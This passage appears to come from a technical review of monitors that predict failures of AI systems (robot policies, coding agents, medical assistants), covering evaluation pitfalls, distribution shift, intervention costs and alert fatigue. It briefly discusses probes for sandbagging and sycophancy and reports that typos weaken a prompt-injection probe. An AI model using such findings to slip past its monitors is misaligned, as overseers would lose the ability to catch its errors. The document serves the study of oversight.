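They then trained a linear probe on the occluded episodes to recognise the last steps before a failure, using one internal state per step from layer 8, 10 or 16. The main test used only failed episodes, so the probe had to rank the last 15 or so steps before the failure above the other steps. At layer 16, its AUROC was 0.972. A signal that didn't use internal states, the variation in the planned action when the image shifted slightly, scored 0.496. The area under the probe's precision-recall curve was only 0.352, because so few steps fall just before a failure that wrongly flagging even a small share of the others makes most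 alarms false.

Using only failed episodes was a sensible precaution, because a probe that merely detected the black rectangle would give all steps of an occluded episode much the same score. This precaution doesn't rule out a probe that tracks only the step number, since the steps before a failure can come late in the episode, especially when the failure is a timeout. Mahato and Ren did not include a baseline that uses only the step number.

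The more serious problem is that Mahato and Ren used the same object arrangements and random seed for training and testing. The simulator starts each episode from a stored arrangement, and the seed fixes whatever would otherwise vary by chance, including the details of the image alteration at each step. Test episode 12 of a task therefore starts from exactly the same scene as training episode 12 and may unfold almost identically. Even with each episode kept on one side of the train-test split, the probe could score well by memorizing when training episode 12 went wrong. Mahato and Ren acknowledge this and describe their result as separating steps in hindsight, not as predicting failure in new episodes.

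Some results in the appendix suggest that the near-copies mattered. When a warning made the robot pause for a few steps, the episodes no longer followed their earlier course, and the layer 16 probe's AUROC fell to 0.815. It fell to 0.740 when a warning made the robot repeat its last movement. Using a monitor's warnings to change what the robot does therefore also changes the conditions under which the monitor has to predict failures.

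Mahato and Ren applied the same probe to episodes with a different kind of damage, camera jitter, which shifts the image and leaves a black edge. The AUROC was 0.689, and the area under the precision-recall curve fell from 0.352 to 0.062. These episodes also shared their starting scenes and seed with the training data, so the result for new episodes would probably be even lower. In a test with altered colours, the policy succeeded in all 100 episodes, so the probe had no failures to detect. This is odd because the policy failed in 43 of 100 episodes with unaltered images, and Mahato and Ren don't explain the difference.

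Finally, they set an alarm threshold at the 95th percentile of the step scores from unaltered episodes and required two consecutive steps above it for a warning. The best probe gave 3.32 warnings per episode. Frequent warnings are almost inevitable under this rule, because 5% of steps exceed the threshold by design and an episode can have hundreds of steps. Some of the warnings may have been correct, since the policy often fails even when the images are unaltered. The paper doesn't report how many failures occurred without a warning at this threshold.

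### Telling hard tasks from failing attempts

AUROC compares every failure with every success, including attempts at different tasks. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, splits it into two parts:

AUROC over all runs = w × AUROC within tasks + (1 − w) × AUROC between tasks

Here w is the share of failure–success pairs in which both runs are attempts at the same task. In an example from *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, a software agent attempts two programming tasks ten times each, solving the first nine times and the second once. A failure score of 0.1 for every attempt at the first task and 0.9 for every attempt at the second ranks 81 of the 100 failure–success pairs correctly, ties on 18 and gets one wrong, for an AUROC of 0.90. Within either task the AUROC is exactly 0.50, because all attempts have the same score, so the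 score can't help anyone decide which attempts at a task to stop.

In this example, 18% of the pairs come from the same task. In the large benchmarks the study examined, the share was below 0.07%, so the usual AUROC almost entirely measures differences between tasks and models. The next table shows results for about 80,000 runs by three Llama 3 models on coding tasks. The scores in every row except the first use visible features of the run so far, such as message lengths, error words and repeated actions.

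| Information used | AUROC, all runs | AUROC within tasks |
|---|---|---|
| The model's usual failure rate on the task | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| First 2 turns | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| First 5 turns | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| First 10 turns | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| First 20 turns | 0.75 | 0.65 |

The score that ignores the run entirely ranks highest by the usual measure. The within-task figures rise as a run goes on. Among runs that lasted at least ten turns, the figure rose from 0.51 after one turn to 0.60 after ten, so the rise isn't only due to short runs dropping out.

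Hidden states were no better at separating successful from failed attempts at the same task. In two open models with ten attempts at each of 500 coding tasks, linear probes after one to ten turns had average within-task AUROCs of 0.51. The same hidden states encoded the length of the run and the software project almost perfectly. When runs from all tasks were pooled, a baseline using only three measures of the run's length so far beat the best probe by 0.03 to 0.09, but it was also useless within tasks. For one of the models, the data rule out a within-task AUROC above about 0.55, but not one of 0.53.

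Bulut found the same pattern in mathematics, using 128 problems that a small reasoning model had answered 256 times each. A probe on the hidden state after only four tokens had an AUROC of 0.849 over all problems, close to the 0.84 reported for a similar probe in an earlier study. Within the 22 problems that had enough failures and successes, the same probe's AUROC was 0.496. The AUROC over all problems also dropped to about 0.55 by the 32nd token, probably because the early hidden states still contain information about the question that fades as the model writes.

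In 3 of the 22 problems, a probe fitted to that problem alone could separate failures from successes after four tokens, with AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.92. In two of these, the failing answers were four to six times shorter than the others, apparently because the model had skipped its reasoning. Bulut also trained a probe after subtracting each problem's average hidden state, which removes most of the information about difficulty. This probe scored 0.49 on new problems after four tokens and 0.56 after 32.

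If a test includes only one attempt per task, w is zero, and even a perfect AUROC can't show that the probe recognises a failing attempt. This applies to medical tests in which the model answers each exam question or patient message once.

Recognising hard tasks is still useful for other decisions, such as which tasks to attempt first. With a budget of two million tokens, one of the open coding models solved 53 tasks when it took them in turn, and about 167 when it started with tasks that needed few tokens and that another model usually solved. For the other open model, adding a monitor that could stop runs after five turns did not improve on such an ordering. In simulations with artificial monitors, stopping runs became worthwhile when the monitor's within-task AUROC reached roughly 0.84 to 0.93. Ruan and colleagues saved many tokens by stopping agents early, but some of that saving may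 have come from giving up on tasks the agents could not have solved anyway.

A score that identifies hard questions can also help a clinic decide which answers a doctor should check. A robot already holding a pot needs a score that shows how the current attempt is going. This may be easier to detect in robots than in coding agents, because a slipping object changes the camera image at once, while a mistaken assumption about a program may have no visible effect for an hour.

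### Removing elapsed time from the hidden states

*Goal-Drift Probes* reports a far stronger early signal. Probes on the hidden states of Qwen2.5-7B, acting as an agent in the text-based household game ALFWorld, predicted failure three steps ahead with an AUROC of 0.989.

A step counter might explain much of that, so the study removed elapsed time from the hidden states. The usual way is to fit a straight line to each number in the hidden state and subtract it:

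adjusted h_t = h_t − (a + b·t)

where t is the step number, and a and b are the values that fit best. Afterwards the AUROC was still at least 0.939 at every layer. This is good evidence that the probes use more than a steadily rising count.

Subtracting a straight line can't remove every effect of time, however. Suppose one number in the hidden state is 0 before step 30 and 1 from then on. Subtracting a line leaves a jump at step 30, and if successful attempts usually end by then, the predictor can still use the jump to identify failures by time alone. A simple, stricter test is to compare failures and successes at the same step.

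The same probes could identify the task with 83% balanced accuracy, so they might also have relied on its difficulty. Their average AUROC of 0.99 on types of task absent from training is evidence against this. Strangely, the AUROC was lower, at 0.88 to 0.91, on two new collections of runs with new random seeds. The original figure may depend partly on something peculiar to the first collection, as Mahato and Ren's may depend on shared seeds. An AUROC of about 0.9 on new runs would still be excellent, but the study's abstract gives no result within tasks, where the coding agents' probes failed.

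### Reading the situation instead of the coming action

A probe may also detect the circumstances in which a model tends to misbehave, rather than whether it is about to misbehave. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* tested this for sandbagging (deliberately doing badly), sycophancy and bias. The text in such experiments often reveals the behaviour, for example when the instructions tell the model to do badly or when the model writes about it in its reasoning. When the researchers filtered out the tokens that revealed the behaviour, the probes' AUROCs fell by 8 to 38 points, depending on the set-up.

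Several of the medical results have the same weakness. Early descriptions of Gemma's hidden states identified unethical requests but not which of them Gemma would carry out. Basu and colleagues trained their hazard probe on both real messages and cases invented by a physician, which differ in style. Such a probe may do well in one hospital because "crushing chest pain" usually accompanies a difficult decision there, but miss a patient who writes that "it feels like someone is sitting on me".

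The remedy is to compare cases in which the situation is the same but the outcome differs. This is easy with a language model, because an engineer can run one message twenty times and see whether the probe separates the bad answers from the good ones. A probe that reads the hidden states before the model writes its first word can't pass this test, because those states are the same in every run. It can only estimate how risky the message is for this model.

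### A checklist for judging a test

These results suggest several checks for anyone who builds a predictor or reads about one.

- Keep every task in the test set out of the training set. Use new starting scenes and new random seeds as well, so that no test episode is a near-copy of a training episode.
- Compare the probe with a score that uses only the length of the run so far, and with one that uses only the task. If the probe doesn't beat both, nobody needs the hidden states.
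- Rank failures and successes within one task, with the same model, and average the results over tasks.
- Take scores at fixed step numbers. A score "after the first quarter" of a run depends on the run's final length, which nobody knows in advance. With one detector for coding agents, this leak raised the AUROC from 0.57 to 0.63.
- Hold out a whole kind of change. A team might train with clutter and covered images and then test with a moved camera.
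- Leave the threshold where it was before the change, and count missed failures and false alarms separately for each condition.

Ranking within tasks requires repeated attempts, but not an enormous number. If a score is useless, its average within-task AUROC varies around 0.5 by chance, with a standard deviation of

σ = √(Σ F·S·(F + S + 1) / 12) / Σ F·S

where F and S are the numbers of failures and successes for each task, and the sums run over tasks. *SAFE*'s data from a real arm include 13 tasks with 30 failures and 30 successes each, which gives σ = 0.021. A test usually detects an effect of 2.8σ, so these data could reveal a within-task AUROC of about 0.56. With only three such tasks, the AUROC would have to be about 0.62. Tasks that the robot always or never completes contribute nothing.

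### Why failures and misses tend to rise together

Robots fail more often when conditions change. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026), a small policy called SmolVLA completed 79% of attempts at a set of simulated tasks. Its success rate fell to 60% with different lighting, 39% with a different starting position of the arm, 34% with altered camera views and 6% with altered instructions. Yet the thresholds for the study's failure detectors came from successful runs under normal conditions, as a real team's probably would.

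If a model fails more often under new conditions, the predictor would miss more failures even if its miss rate stayed the same. Suppose it misses 20% of failures. In 100 attempts under normal conditions, SmolVLA fails 21 times and the predictor misses about 4 of those failures. With altered camera views, SmolVLA fails 66 times and the predictor misses about 13. If the miss rate also doubles to 40%, the predictor misses about 26.

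The miss rate is likely to rise too, because the policy and the probe depend on the same hidden states. An unfamiliar image produces unfamiliar hidden states, and the policy fails because its later layers handle them badly. The probe was also trained on familiar hidden states, so it becomes less reliable in the attempts that most need a warning. A force sensor in the gripper wouldn't have this weakness, although it has others.

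Podolinsky and colleagues measured how much early failure detection worsened as tasks became less familiar. Their probe scored about 68 out of 100 on familiar tasks, compared with about 20 for random alarms. Its score fell to 40 on new tasks that used familiar skills and was only slightly lower, at 39, when a whole skill was new. *SAFE*'s LSTM declined more steadily, from about 65 on familiar tasks to 40 on new tasks with familiar skills and 30 with a new skill.

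Distribution shift can also cause more false alarms, because the predictor may give high scores to successful attempts if normal work on a new task looks unusual to it. When Podolinsky and colleagues applied thresholds based on peak scores to unseen tasks, the false-alarm rate stayed within its target in at most 21% of tests, far less often than on familiar tasks. Their Learn-then-Test method, which is designed to limit both false alarms and missed or late detections, did better. On unseen tasks, it met the false-alarm target in 40 to 86% of tests and the timely-detection target in 57 to 90%.

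Even switching control of the robot from a person to a learned policy can have this effect. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* describes an attempt to avoid collecting new runs by setting a detector's threshold from the human demonstrations used to train the policy. False alarms rose significantly because the policy's small errors carried it into positions absent from the demonstrations, which the detector flagged as failures.

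False alarms can also lead to missed failures. Staff who face an alarm on every second attempt will raise the alarm threshold until the robot can work, and the higher threshold lets more failures through.

### Adding changed conditions to training and calibration

A team that can guess what will change can collect runs with those changes in advance. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) extends *SAFE* in this way. It alters a normal task by adding a distracting object, rewording the instruction, or both, then runs the policy again on the altered task and records whether the policy succeeds. The new run is a real attempt with its own hidden states, not an edited copy of the old one. In simulation, the method discards a new run if the gripper's path is nearly the same as in an earlier run with the same task and outcome.

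Adding these runs to the training data changes the probe's scores, while adding them to the calibration data changes only the time-varying threshold. SAFECAST does both. Rajaprakash and colleagues trained their detectors on simulated LIBERO tasks and tested them on LIBERO-Plus, which alters those tasks in many ways. They also ran tests on a real Franka arm with new objects, new tasks, clutter, different lighting and different starting positions.

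They report F1, which combines precision and sensitivity:

F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity)

Each value in the next table is an average over nine target false-alarm rates, from 10% to 90%, and over 30 repetitions. "Area" is what the paper calls ROC-AUC.

| Test | F1, always predicting failure | F1, *SAFE* | F1, SAFECAST | Area, *SAFE* | Area, SAFECAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
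| π0, simulation | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| OpenVLA, simulation | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| π0, real arm | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| π0-FAST, real arm | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.67 |

SAFECAST beats *SAFE* in every row, but with π0 on the real arm both had a lower F1 than a rule that always predicts failure. That rule catches every failure, and its precision equals the failure rate, which was about 58% here, so its F1 is 2 × 0.58 / 1.58, or 0.73. Neither detector reached 0.73 at any target false-alarm rate tested, up to 90%. F1 favors the simple rule because it doesn't count successful attempts that are correctly left to continue, and a robot that always stops is useless. But the detectors' low scores also show that they missed many failures. At a 10% target false-alarm rate, *SAFE*'s F1 was 0.17 and SAFECAST's was 0.30. Unless nearly all of their alarms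 were wrong, *SAFE* missed roughly nine in ten failures and SAFECAST about four in five. Adding the altered runs only to the training data worked better here, but still missed about two-thirds of failures.

The areas need even more careful interpretation, because 0.5 doesn't mean guessing. A normal AUROC covers every threshold, from one that never triggers to one that always does. Rajaprakash and colleagues add up the area only over the thresholds they tried, so the total starts at 0, grows with each looser threshold and omits any area beyond the last one. For *SAFE* with π0 on the real arm, the area was 0.002 at the 10% target, 0.10 at 50% and 0.27 at 90%.

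A detector can therefore increase its area just by raising more alarms. Suppose a detector raises alarms at random, and its loosest threshold produces false alarms in 60% of successes. Its area is 0.6²/2, or 0.18. If the loosest threshold produced false alarms in 80% of successes, the area would be 0.32, with alarms that were still random. An effect like this probably contributed to the published gains. For π0-FAST on the real arm, changing only the calibration data raised the area from 0.55 to 0.66. The probe and its scores were the same, so a normal AUROC would have changed little.

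The F1 gains are more trustworthy, but they may come partly from having more data. In simulation, *SAFE*'s probe for π0 was trained on only 16 failures, and the altered runs added another 15. More variety didn't reliably help. Detectors trained with different lighting, coloured tabletops and instructions in the passive voice generally did worse than those trained with distracting objects and simple rewording. The LIBERO-Plus results cover the whole benchmark, so they don't show how many failures SAFECAST misses under the kinds of change left out of its training.

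### Hospitals, patients, records and model versions

Changes that affect a medical predictor are harder to see than a black rectangle. Each can make the predictor miss more errors without any sign of trouble in its output.

When a predictor is moved to another hospital, the patients, referral habits and local rules are different. A message about fever, for example, needs a different answer at a cancer centre than at a family doctor's practice. If the assistant makes kinds of errors at the new hospital that were rare at the old one, the predictor has had few examples to learn from. The same can happen within a single hospital when it opens the assistant to a new group, such as children or people who write in a second language. If the new group is small, the overall miss rate may hardly change even if the predictor misses many of that group's errors, so the hospital has to count misses for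 that group separately.

Documentation can change while patients stay the same, for example when doctors adopt a new abbreviation or a new record system puts the medication list before the complaint. Such changes preserve the meaning but alter the tokens, which the hidden states depend on. *Latent Undertow* measured how ordinary typing errors affect a probe for prompt injection, meaning hostile instructions hidden in a text. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, about three typos per message cut the share of attacks the probe caught by 12 percentage points, although the typos didn't substantially change the meaning or the model's reply. Recalibrating the threshold couldn't close the gap.

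That probe read the hidden state at a single position. A typo mainly disturbs the tokens next to it, and its effect largely fades within about ten tokens. Probes that combined many positions lost at most half a point when the errors were in one place, but about four points when they were spread through the message. Patients' messages contain many such errors. A team could test for this loss before deployment by adding typos and local abbreviations to its stored messages and counting how many alarms disappear.

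A new version of the language model is the most drastic change, because the same message then produces different hidden states. If these have the same length as the old ones, the old probe still runs and outputs plausible scores, so nothing alerts the staff. Retraining the probe requires newly labelled errors, and a better model makes fewer. Its errors may also be harder to predict. Across 17 models in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, the within-task AUROC fell with capability, from 0.83 for the weakest model to below 0.50 for the two strongest. Those predictions were based on the agents' visible behaviour, not their hidden states, and the models differed in more than capability. Smaller changes can also matter, such as the sampling temperature in Liu's test on exam questions.

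The Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of American hospitals used, is the best-known example of a predictor performing worse at a new hospital than its developer had reported. It computed a weighted sum of ordinary entries in the patient's record, such as vital signs and laboratory results, and did not read hidden states. Its developer built it with data from three health systems and reported AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.83. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reports an AUROC of 0.63 on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. At the threshold the hospital used, the model raised an alarm in 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the 2,552 cases of sepsis, and about seven alarms in eight were false.

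The change of hospital explains only part of the gap. Wong and colleagues also used a different definition of sepsis and counted only scores from before its onset. When they included scores from the first three hours after onset, the result improved substantially. A doctor who already suspects sepsis orders tests and antibiotics, and a model can pick these up from the record. The developer's figures may therefore have given the model credit for detecting cases that staff already suspected.

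No published study appears to have trained a hidden-state probe at one hospital and tested it at another. The Michigan result is a reason to expect worse performance at the second hospital, but it can't be used to estimate how much worse, because new wording may affect a probe on a language model more or less than new patients affect a sum of laboratory values. A proper test would freeze the language model, the probe and the threshold, collect messages at the second hospital, and have clinicians there judge the assistant's answers without seeing the scores. They would also have to judge a sample of the answers that raised no alarm, to find errors the probe missed.

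## Responding to an alarm

An alarm has no effect unless it triggers a response, but the response can ruin an attempt that would have succeeded. A team therefore has to test the alarm and the response together. Responses differ mainly in how much time they need.

| Response | What happens | What it assumes about the time left |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | The robot freezes, or the agent ends its run | Almost no time needed, but freezing must be safe at that moment |
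| Retreat | The arm retraces its recent path and the policy tries again | Enough for the way back and a second try, with the object still in reach |
| Replan | Another model rewords the instruction or makes a new plan | The scene can wait for seconds or minutes |
| Withhold the answer | The system holds the text until someone checks it | Nobody has read it yet, and the patient can wait for the check |
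| Hand over | A person takes the controls or the case | More than the person needs to notice, understand and act |
| Alter the computation | The system changes hidden states or token scores | The error has not yet appeared in the output |

Replanning can be slow. *FastHarness* (2026), in which a separate model reviews a robot's actions, reports one rollout where recovering from a dropped bottle took 480 seconds. Any late response may achieve nothing. In *RESETTLE* (2026), a robot knocked a bowl down and moved on before the recovery routine started, and the routine never dealt with the bowl. Altering the model's computation is fast but has worked poorly so far. In triage, the best result from steering was correcting a quarter of Qwen's missed hazards, and SingProbe-Med made an eighth of the erroneous answers safe.

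### An accurate critic that made agents worse

In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model, the critic, to predict when a language-model agent would fail. The critic uses the text of the agent's steps, not the agent's hidden states. It had an AUROC of 0.94 on steps from tasks absent from its training data. Those steps came from only 21 tasks in two benchmarks of very different difficulty, so the critic may have scored well partly by telling hard tasks from easy ones.

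When the predicted chance of failure passed 60%, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again (a rollback) or left the action in place and warned the agent that it was likely to fail. It could intervene up to three times per run. The team tested four versions, using each response with both the critic's raw probabilities and recalibrated ones. HotPotQA questions require facts from several documents, GAIA tests general assistants, and ALFWorld is the household game used in *Goal-Drift Probes*.

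| Benchmark and agent | Success without critic | Success with critic, four versions |
|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA, Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 49.7 to 54.7% |
| HotPotQA, GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 66.7 to 70.3% |
| HotPotQA, MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 34.7 to 38.5% |
| GAIA, Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | 8.9 to 14.5% |
| GAIA, GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | 23.3 to 31.1% |
| GAIA, MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | 12.2 to 16.7% |
| ALFWorld, Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | 6.9 to 8.6% |
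| ALFWorld, GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 13.4 to 15.8% |
| ALFWorld, MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | 15.3 to 16.6% |

On HotPotQA, rollback with raw probabilities left GLM-4.7's success rate unchanged and cut MiniMax-M2.1's by 26 points. MiniMax-M2.1's success rate fell even more on GAIA, though that test has only 30 tasks.

In every HotPotQA run that the critic spoiled, the agent would have answered correctly within its first two steps if left alone. One agent, asked when a variety show began, correctly answered 1974, but after three interventions it searched at length and settled on 2004. Interventions also used up the agents' limited steps, and the share of MiniMax's HotPotQA runs that ended without an answer rose from 3% to 46%.

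Vasudev and colleagues think rollbacks affected GLM and MiniMax differently partly because of the number of interventions. Recalibration cut interventions from 2.5 to 0.7 per task for GLM but barely changed them for MiniMax. This explains little, because rollbacks did not harm GLM even before recalibration. The agents evidently differ in how well they handle interruptions.

A critic that intervened only in runs that were going to fail would have raised success on HotPotQA by only 4 to 8 points. Running each task twice and always keeping the better result would have gained 7 to 11 points, but that would require a perfect judge, which nobody has. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026) sensibly recommends comparing responses at equal numbers of attempts, because a second try often succeeds by luck.

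### When rescues outnumber spoiled successes

Let p be the share of tasks that fail without intervention, r the share of those failures that the intervention rescues, and d the share of successes that it spoils. The success rate then changes by

p·r − (1 − p)·d

The first term counts rescued failures and the second counts spoiled successes. The change is positive when p·r + p·d > d, or

p > d / (r + d)

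In one set of 100 HotPotQA questions, Qwen-3-8B succeeded on 58 and failed on 42. The interventions turned 7 of the failures into successes and 11 of the successes into failures, so r is 7/42 (17%) and d is 11/58 (19%). The break-even failure rate is 0.19/(0.17 + 0.19), or about 53%. The agent failed only 42% of the time, so the interventions caused a net loss of four successes.

Vasudev and colleagues recommend measuring these rates before deployment by running 50 to 100 tasks with and without the intervention. They recommend deploying it only if the failure rate p exceeds the break-even rate by a safety margin. In a pilot with 50 ALFWorld tasks, Qwen failed 89% of the time, with r at about 12% and d at about 56%. The break-even rate was 82%, so the test predicted a gain. On the full set of 202 tasks, the best version gained 2.8 points.

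The pilot predicted the size of the gain less accurately. At the full set's failure rate of 94%, the pilot's rates imply a gain of about 8 points. Its estimate of d is rough because an agent that succeeds 11% of the time provides only five or six successes in 50 tasks. The study's pooled counts don't help either, because they list 61 rescues and 62 spoiled successes for MiniMax, which can't be reconciled with its collapse.

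Intervening may not help even when a model fails often. Qwen failed 81% of GAIA tasks and still did worse with every version of the critic, so the interventions must have turned successes into failures at more than four times the rate that they turned failures into successes.

### What robots gained from acting on alarms

A few robot studies have measured task success after an alarm, not just detection. Landeg and Tambe (2026), in *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack*, measured it for alarms based on the policy's hidden states. When a probe's failure score passes a threshold, a controller makes the arm retrace its recent motion, then lets the unchanged policy try again. The retreat counts against the rollout's time limit, which was the same with and without the controller.

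| Policy on LIBERO-Long | Success alone | Success with retreat | Net reduction in failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 61.0% | 68.4% | 19% |
| π0-FAST | 85.3% | 92.4% | 48% |
| π0.5 | 94.7% | 96.3% | 30% |

On three sets of tasks shorter than those in LIBERO-Long (also called LIBERO-10), the changes ranged from −0.4 to +1.3 points, except for a 5.1-point gain with SmolVLA. The π0.5 result is uncertain because the gain was only 0.7 points on the random seeds that Landeg and Tambe had not used for tuning. A lower threshold combined with longer retreats made π0.5 worse by 1.9 points. On the easiest tasks, π0.5 had 124 successes for every failure, so turning 1% of the successes into failures would cancel out the benefit of rescuing every failure.

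The probe had seen all these tasks in training, but there is some evidence that the method also works on new ones. On MetaWorld, another simulated benchmark, Landeg and Tambe trained the probe only on tasks of medium difficulty and tested it on all 50 tasks. All twelve settings improved SmolVLA's success rate, by 2.4 to 5.2 points.

These results don't show how much the hidden states contributed, because Landeg and Tambe did not compare the alarm with retreats at a fixed time. *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?* (Sheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) makes that comparison for a monitor that detects stalled motion. On a simulated task in which π0.5 hits a block with a hammer, the monitor and a trained correction network together raised the success rate by 13.5 percentage points from a baseline of 54%. A timer followed by a scripted retreat raised it by 15.3 points, and pausing the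 arm changed it by less than two points. On three other tasks, the correction network had no detectable effect.

Sheng and colleagues also reran the policy without correction as a control. Of the hammer rollouts that had failed at first, 63.5% succeeded with correction, but 43.2% succeeded without it. About two-thirds of the apparent rescues were therefore luck. This makes other recovery rates hard to interpret, such as the 75 to 77% reported in *VLA-Corrector* (2026). *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* (2026) found that policies on a small desktop arm recovered from errors unaided in 3 to 31% of cases, depending on the policy. The net change in success is a safer measure, because chance rescues and chance losses cancel out on average.

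*Body and Soul* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the best overall result, but its method doesn't use hidden states. GPT-6 Astra watched the camera images while a frozen policy worked on 200 simulated household scenes. When progress stalled, it reworded the instruction, and if that failed, it could move the arm itself. Success rose from 57.5% to 70.5%, as 37 failures became successes and 11 successes became failures. Rollouts in which it only reworded the instruction account for 12 of the gains and 2 of the losses, while those in which it took over the arm account for 15 gains and 9 losses. The other ten gains involved no intervention. Takeovers mostly happened in harder situations, so these counts don't prove that taking over is a worse response.

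Each rollout required an average of 71 requests to GPT-6 Astra for about 57 seconds of simulated motion. A real robot would probably spend much longer waiting for replies than moving.

#### The price of stopping and starting over

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues calculated when it is worthwhile to stop a simulated robot and reset the scene. They gave one reset a weight of 1 and a typical successful attempt a weight of 0.1. OpenVLA-OFT failed about 14% of the time, or 0.16 failures for every success. On this scale, stopping a failure at its first step saves about 0.23. A false alarm adds about 1.3, because someone has to reset the scene and the robot has to complete the task again. Even a detector that catches every failure at its first step is therefore worthwhile only if its false-alarm rate is below about 0.16 × 0.23 / 1.3, or 2.8%.

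On either of the two strong policies, no real monitor tested had lower costs than never intervening. A hidden-state probe modelled on *SAFE* had a false-alarm rate of 26.5% on new tasks, although its threshold was meant to give 5%. Replacing the reset with a short recovery routine cut the extra cost to between a third and a thirteenth of its previous level, but still produced no clear benefit. The probe sometimes reduced costs slightly when the policy had been weakened so that it failed more often.

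This calculation counts only time, since every failure in the study was a timeout. If a robot's failure can break a pot or injure someone, many more false alarms are acceptable. Early stopping is more attractive for language agents, which can usually restart with little loss. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* cites a system that saved 15 to 20% of tokens by restarting unpromising runs, with 5% false alarms.

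### When stopping is dangerous

Freezing is usually safe for a robot with an empty gripper above a table. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, distinguishes between removing the immediate hazard, restoring the conditions for finishing the task, and resuming the task. In some situations, freezing doesn't even remove the hazard.

If an arm freezes while holding a full pot, the pot stays in the air and can keep slipping. It is safer to keep hold of the pot, lower it onto a clear surface, confirm that the surface supports it, and only then let go. The recovery routine that Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues tested lowers the arm for a fixed six steps and opens the gripper without checking what is underneath. Retreating can also drop the object. Landeg and Tambe's controller replays the gripper's commands in reverse, so the gripper opens if the retreat goes back past the moment of the grasp,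 and the arm returns only roughly to where it picked the object up. Sheng and colleagues say that a badly timed retreat on a real robot could also cause a collision.

Tissue moves as the patient breathes, so a surgical instrument that locks in place can pull on it or cut it. Automatic withdrawal is also risky if the instrument is holding a vessel or has a needle halfway through a stitch. A reasonable fallback is to stop advancing, limit the force, let the instrument yield to the tissue's movement, and keep hold of anything that would bleed if released. A surgeon then has to take over at once, which rules out a supervisor watching several operations from elsewhere.

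A triage assistant that withholds its answer leaves the patient without advice. Someone with severe asthma may wait for the reply, or conclude that the matter isn't urgent. The system should instead immediately send a message, written in advance by clinicians, that lists danger signs, explains how to get emergency help and states when a nurse will call. If no nurse opens the case in time, the system should pass it to someone else. In the earlier example of 10,000 medical answers, the loosest alarm setting flagged 1,209. At five minutes each, staff would need about 100 hours to check them.

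### Handing over to a person

A handover succeeds only if the lead time is longer than the takeover time, which includes noticing the alarm, understanding the situation and taking control. At a middle threshold, the alarms that Rogers and colleagues tested came a median of 160 steps before the point of no return. At 20 steps per second, the rate that Shen and colleagues used, this is eight seconds. Suppose a supervisor needs eight seconds to take over: two to look up, four to understand the scene and two to take the controls. About half of the alarms that came before the point of no return would still be too late. At the strictest threshold, the median was 70 steps, or 3.5 seconds, so most of them would be too late.

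Asking a person for help can work when the requests are well chosen. *Physical AI* describes a study of ThriftyDAgger, a system that calls a person when a robot's situation is unfamiliar or failure seems likely. Ten people supervised simulated robots inserting pegs while they played a memory card game. Both the robots and the people performed better than with the next-best system, and the robots interrupted people less. But a slow response does little harm in this task, because a simulated robot can safely pause while inserting a peg.

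Clinicians dismiss most of the automatic alerts they already receive. The review *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* reports that clinicians overrode 49 to 96% of drug-interaction alerts across health systems, with a median of 87%. One hospital's system produced 48 alerts per admission, and a later assessment found 92% of them clinically insignificant. The hospital withdrew the system and introduced a more selective version that produced 75% fewer alerts and that staff accepted better.

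People also seem to pay less attention to each alert when they receive more of them. In a study of UK hospitals cited in *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift reported being less vigilant and overrode more alerts than nurses who received fewer than 10. The data are partly self-reported, and busier wards may both produce more alerts and tire nurses more.

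Clinicians are sometimes right to override an alert. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* found that each additional alert made an override more likely, but some of these alerts were for painkillers that the patient had already taken without trouble. *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* notes that researchers have mostly inferred fatigue from overrides and response times, so a high override rate alone doesn't show that staff have stopped reading the alerts.

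These figures come from conventional alerts, not from probes on language models, but they show how much of a predictor's sensitivity could be lost when clinicians dismiss its alarms. In the example of 10,000 answers, the loosest setting caught 259 of 500 errors. If clinicians dismissed 87% of alarms, whether right or wrong, they would act on about 34 of those 259 errors. They would probably act on more, because about one alarm in five would be right, compared with fewer than one in ten at the hospital that withdrew its system.

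### When silence passes for approval

People may also rely too much on an automated adviser, which researchers call automation bias. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes following wrong advice from failing to act because the system gave no prompt. An alarm that misses a failure can lead to the second mistake, because a clinician who sees no alarm may assume that something has checked the answer.

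Most of the measurements concern wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment where 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions reduced the share of correct readings from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. In a simulation cited in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, 223 health professionals were less accurate with wrong AI advice than without help.

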